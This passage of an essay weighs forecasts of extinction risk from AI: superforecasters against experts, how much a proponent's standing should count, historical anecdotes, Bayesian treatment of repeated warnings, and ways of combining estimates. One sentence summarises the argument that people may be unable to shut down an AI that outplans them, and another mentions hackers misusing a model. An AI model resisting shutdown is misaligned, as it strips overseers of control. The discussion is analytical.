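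Even this small improvement depends on whose probability for the discovery is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because Yael's present estimate is the average of the two possible later ones. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap shrinks to an expected 20.9 points. Learning whether the discovery happens is useful mainly because it would test whether Yael expects dangerous abilities too soon.

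Mathematically, the sceptics can't expect to change their minds much. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The median sceptic would become ten times as worried if evaluators found the abilities in question, but the sceptics considered this very unlikely. Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from the worried group becoming less worried after nothing happened.

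The METR question can resolve as yes at any time, but it can't resolve as no until the end of 2030. The superforecasters' recent change of mind about AI's importance doesn't settle the question about their own estimates. A yes on that question requires their median probability of extinction to reach 5% in 2030, more than ten times what it was in the XPT.

### Different expectations about speed

Over longer periods the two groups disagreed much less. The sceptics put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans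 as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics could therefore give 0.12% without thinking AI was safe, because they expected the dangerous part to take much longer. They also tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 40% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. If survival requires three steps and each has an 80% chance, it is 49%. A good record of forecasting elections is little help in deciding which list of steps to use.

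Early results may still help indirectly, by correcting people's expectations about timing. In a survey at the end of the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts who answered the same three questions gave 2%, 6% and 7%. If faster progress made superforecasters certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, their answers imply that they would roughly quadruple their estimate for 2100, to half of the 2% that experts gave without that assumption.

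A better test of whether short-run skill lasts will be possible in 2030, when many more XPT questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on the early questions with their accuracy over five to eight years, and to check whether those who do well over the longer period hold different views on existential risk. Most of the cruxes from the 22-person project will also have resolved by then. In its summary of that project, the institute leaves open how much to trust a group's risk estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

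## How much the standing of a proponent should count

Nobody will know for years how accurate long-run forecasts are, so people often judge them by who made them. News reports of Hinton's 10% forecast tend to mention his Nobel Prize, and many readers probably take the number more seriously because of it.

The prize shows that one very able scientist holds this view, but a reader needs a survey to learn how many of his colleagues share it. In the survey Hanania discusses, AI researchers disagreed widely about the risk. Only an argument can explain why disaster might happen, for instance that people may be unable to shut down a system that plans better than they do. The quality of that argument doesn't depend on whether a laureate or a student makes it.

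People who mix these up can count the same evidence twice. A listener who has studied Hinton's argument and found it convincing learns little more from his endorsement, which was mainly a sign that a convincing argument might exist. For a listener with a good survey of the field, Hinton is one more respondent. His standing matters most to someone who has no survey and can't follow the argument.

### Tests a layperson can apply

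In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Novices can rarely judge the arguments directly, because many of the premises take a specialist to check. But they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts all the other's evidence and the other never answers, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and polished manner is a much weaker sign, since debaters can train for it. On AI risk, the rebuttal test does not clearly favour either side. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics and the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could each summarise the other side's best arguments.

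Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider basic. A doctorate is therefore good evidence that someone knows the field but poor evidence that the field's shared assumptions are right.

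Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. Only 5% of the studies funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by non-profits. Part of that gap could come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but a novice would still be right to trust the non-profit-funded studies more. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to notice. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders because it competes with other fields for money.

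He thinks track records may be the best test. A novice today can't tell whether an astronomer is right that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. The test is of little use for predictions of extinction, but it works for specialists' interim claims about what AI will do and when.

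A listener could instead try to settle the question without relying on anyone's reputation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage over novices. The paper also rejects how Goldman sets up the problem.

### Rutherford, Simon and Hinton

Much of the popular debate about standing relies on anecdotes. People who fear AI often quote Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy shortly before others released it. People who doubt AI's importance prefer to cite Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who expected far too much of machines, or Hinton's prediction about radiologists. All three were leaders in their fields, and the popular version of each anecdote leaves out part of what he said.

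Rutherford had won a Nobel Prize for his work on radioactivity, and his laboratory had split the lithium nucleus with a particle accelerator in 1932. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that looking for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was "talking moonshine", according to the London *Times* report reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he ruled out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

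The careful version was correct. Only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus and split it. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, so a machine firing million-volt protons used nearly six million times as much energy as it produced. But the version in the *Times* soon looked foolish. Chemists in Berlin found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists quickly explained it. Wartime research on chain reactions led to nuclear weapons, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011).

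Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks he played it down on purpose because he feared a new weapon. This view has some support, since around 1930 Rutherford privately told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that wild speculation in the press irritated him. If Jenkin is right, a listener who trusted Rutherford's knowledge would still have been misled, because Rutherford wasn't sharing what he knew.

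Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either date. However, Simon was forecasting what would be technically possible. He went on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he did not expect machines to replace everyone.

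Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. His claim was narrower than the common summary, that radiology would cease to exist, but his advice was still bad, because following it would have left hospitals short of doctors.

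### Why a list of mistakes gives no error rate

These stories show that eminent people can be very wrong in either direction, but not how often they are. If eminent scientists had made 1,000 bold public forecasts, a writer could easily find three good anecdotes about mistakes whether 100 or 600 of the forecasts were wrong. Estimating the error rate requires a list that also includes the forecasts that came true and those too dull to repeat. The Japanese surveys provide such a list for whole panels, but nobody seems to have one for famous individuals.

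The history of atomic energy shows how much depends on whom one quotes. Badash and colleagues collected statements from the four decades before fission and name thirteen present or future Nobel laureates who took part in the debate. Some of the statements are in this table:

| Year | Scientist | View of atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky | People will inevitably control it, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century |
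| 1922 | Francis Aston | Controlling it may be humanity's greatest achievement |
| 1933 | Ernest Rutherford | Moonshine, at least with present methods |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence | Uncertain, but worth trying to hit more nuclei |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Fruitless, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Possible if a reaction started by neutrons releases more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists will learn to cause explosive nuclear chain reactions |
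| 1936 | Niels Bohr | Practical use looks more remote as knowledge advances |

Someone who trusted the most famous names in 1936 would probably have sided with Einstein, Bohr and Rutherford, and been wrong. But counting the table's rows would not give an error rate, because historians picked the statements and Vernadsky's "perhaps in a century" was very unlikely to be wrong.

Landau's remark was more useful than the others because it contained a testable argument. A physicist who took it seriously would have known which experiment to watch for, whatever they thought of Landau, who was then in his twenties. Badash and colleagues think that only Leo Szilard seriously pursued the idea of a chain reaction, and he kept it secret, so no survey of opinion would have picked up his reasoning.

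The record of AI predictions is also a poor sample. In one collection of individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people whom one interviewer approached in 2011 and 2012. Some famous quotations may not be real. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable. For example, it gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

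Cautious statements are less memorable as anecdotes than bold ones. For example, John McCarthy, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take between five and 500 years.

### Where leading figures stand

In 2018 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. They now disagree about how dangerous AI is. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton gave his 10% estimate in September 2026.

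LeCun said in March 2025 that making language models larger would not produce human-level AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model to automate much of a spying campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, LeCun replied that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator, meaning that some companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would shut out competitors who release their models openly.

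Credentials can't settle a dispute between three people who share a prize for the same work. Their best-known success can't settle it either, because all three backed neural networks when most of the field doubted the approach. That success is good evidence that each of them understands the technology, but they disagree about what it will lead to.

The leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased systems perform. They also have money at stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A warning like this could scare off customers and bring regulation, which suggests that he means it. But it could also make Anthropic's products sound powerful, or encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Huang, who objected to Hinton's number, sells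 the chips that AI companies use and would lose sales if governments slowed them down. His financial interest favors one side more clearly than Amodei's does, but that doesn't make his objection wrong.

Company leaders also expect faster progress than most specialists do. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems matching Nobel laureates in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. LEAP's experts mostly forecast slower progress, and their median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. People who hear mainly from company leaders will therefore get the wrong idea of what the field expects. The wider field could still be wrong, since LEAP's experts have underestimated AI's results on several tests.

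### What one warning is worth

A simple calculation shows how far a warning should move someone who can't judge the argument. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that a technology is highly dangerous. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an eminent scientist would warn about it 60% of the time if the danger is high and 30% of the time if it is low. A warning is then twice as likely if the danger is high, so it doubles the odds:

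odds after = odds before × (60% / 30%)

The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, or about 2%. The listener should be twice as worried but still think the danger is probably low. The increase is small mostly because of the 30% false alarm rate. If eminent scientists gave false alarms only 1% of the time, the same warning would raise the estimate to about 38%.

Each further warning doubles the odds again if the scientists reach their views separately. But suppose the later ones have read the same books or trust the first scientist. Once the first has warned, each of them joins in 80% of the time if the danger is high and 70% of the time if it is low. Their warnings then multiply the odds by only 80/70, or about 1.14:

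| Warnings | Independent | Later ones mostly follow the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 3.3% |

If the later scientists were just as likely to follow a mistaken warning as a correct one, their agreement would add no evidence. Goldman derives this with the same kind of calculation, and it applies even to people who only sometimes follow the leader. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. But if a hundred careful scientists follow someone because they checked that person's earlier work, their support is evidence about the leader, especially for a listener who knew nothing about the leader before, though it is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be.

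AI researchers' views are only partly independent of each other. Some experts in the XPT, for example, based their forecasts on Ord's book, so their agreement with him was weaker evidence than it seemed. Agreement among superforecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them discuss their forecasts with each other.

A sound estimate also counts the scientists who don't warn. In the invented example, a scientist has a 40% chance of staying calm if the danger is high and a 70% chance if it is low, so each calm scientist multiplies the odds of high danger by 4/7. If three out of ten independent scientists warn and seven don't, the estimate should fall from 1% to about 0.16%. Someone who hears only the three warnings will put it at 7.5%, nearly fifty times as high. This error is easy to make because newspapers are more likely to report warnings than the lack of them.

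### Combining 3% and 0.38%

A listener who has the medians of two groups instead of individual opinions would naturally combine them. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, which gives a plain average of 1.69%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds are 0.0309 to 1 and the superforecasters' are 0.0038 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.0109 to 1, a probability of 1.07%. If that were the true probability, both groups would be wrong by the same factor, about 2.8 in odds.

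Someone who thinks that one group is right but can't tell which should use the plain average. Someone who thinks that both groups are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, with errors that multiply rather than add, has a reason to use the geometric mean of the odds. The choice matters more when the lower figure is very low. If the superforecasters had said 0.038%, the plain average would fall only to 1.52%, but the geometric mean of the odds would be 0.34%.

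A proponent's standing could affect the result through the weight given to each group's forecast. A listener who trusts the experts twice as much as the superforecasters gets 2.13% from the weighted average and 1.52% from the weighted odds. With the weights reversed, the answers are 1.25% and 0.76%. Reversing the weights lowers the answer by 40–50%, while switching from the average to the odds lowers it by about 30–40%. With these figures, which group the listener trusts more matters slightly more than which formula they use, but all four answers are within a factor of three of each other.

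### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a theory, as scientists do when they estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a guess unless the forecaster's record supports it.

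They also doubt that a record could support it. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except for never giving a probability below 1%. The second would exaggerate every risk below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around a trillion forecasts with Brier scores, or around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. So a forecaster could have an excellent record and still enormously exaggerate rare dangers.

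The objection to relying on a scientist's standing is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do with AI should be able to explain why to the people the restrictions burden, and saying that "an eminent scientist put the risk at 10%" is not an explanation. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Hinton's estimate as an argument.

Avoiding estimates altogether is harder. Suppose officials think a proposed rule is worth its cost only if the risk of extinction is above 1%. If they reject the rule, they are acting as though the risk is lower, whether or not they write down a number. The experts' estimate of 3% would justify the rule, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Both ways of combining the two estimates would justify it, though one only barely. The officials therefore have to judge whether the risk is above 1%, even if they don't estimate it exactly.

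Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That works for cheap measures with other benefits, but not for expensive ones that make sense only if the risk is substantial. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader objected in a comment, this is a confident claim about the same uncertain subject, so it needs its own evidence.

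They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom must prove their case. That may be a fair rule for debating new laws, but a listener who wants the best estimate has to look for errors in both directions. Low estimates are also hard to test. If a forecaster gives one-in-a-million odds to events that happen one time in ten thousand, about ten thousand of those forecasts must resolve, on average, before one of the events happens and exposes the mistake.

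Narayanan and Kapoor add that if the XPT's figures must be used, the superforecasters' deserve more trust, because research shows that domain experts forecast less well. The contests on resolved questions only weakly support that claim about domain experts.

### The same discount for people who dismiss the risk

Any reason for discounting an eminent person's warning has to apply to an eminent person's reassurance too. If Hinton is outside his expertise when he talks about the fate of humanity, as Cantrill argues, so is LeCun. If commercial interests make Amodei's warning suspect, they also make Huang's objection suspect. And if Hinton's mistake about radiologists counts against him, LeCun's record has to count as well. LeCun said in 2022 that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were answering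 questions about such situations correctly within about a year. He could still be right that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, and Hinton could still be right about AI.

Discounting only one side's statements can badly distort an estimate. If five of the invented scientists warn of the danger and five stay calm, their statements taken at face value raise the estimate from 1% to 1.9%. A listener who distrusts all public statements by eminent people might weaken each one by taking the square root of its effect on the odds, which gives 1.4%. But a listener who weakens only the warnings ends up at 0.35%, about a third of the starting estimate.

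Applying the same rule to everyone can still lead a listener to discount some people's views more than others'. Builders and risk specialists enter the field for different reasons, and some people have more money at stake than others. A listener may have good grounds to trust LeCun more than Hinton, or the reverse, but those grounds must concern the person's reasons, interests or record, not whether the conclusion is alarming.
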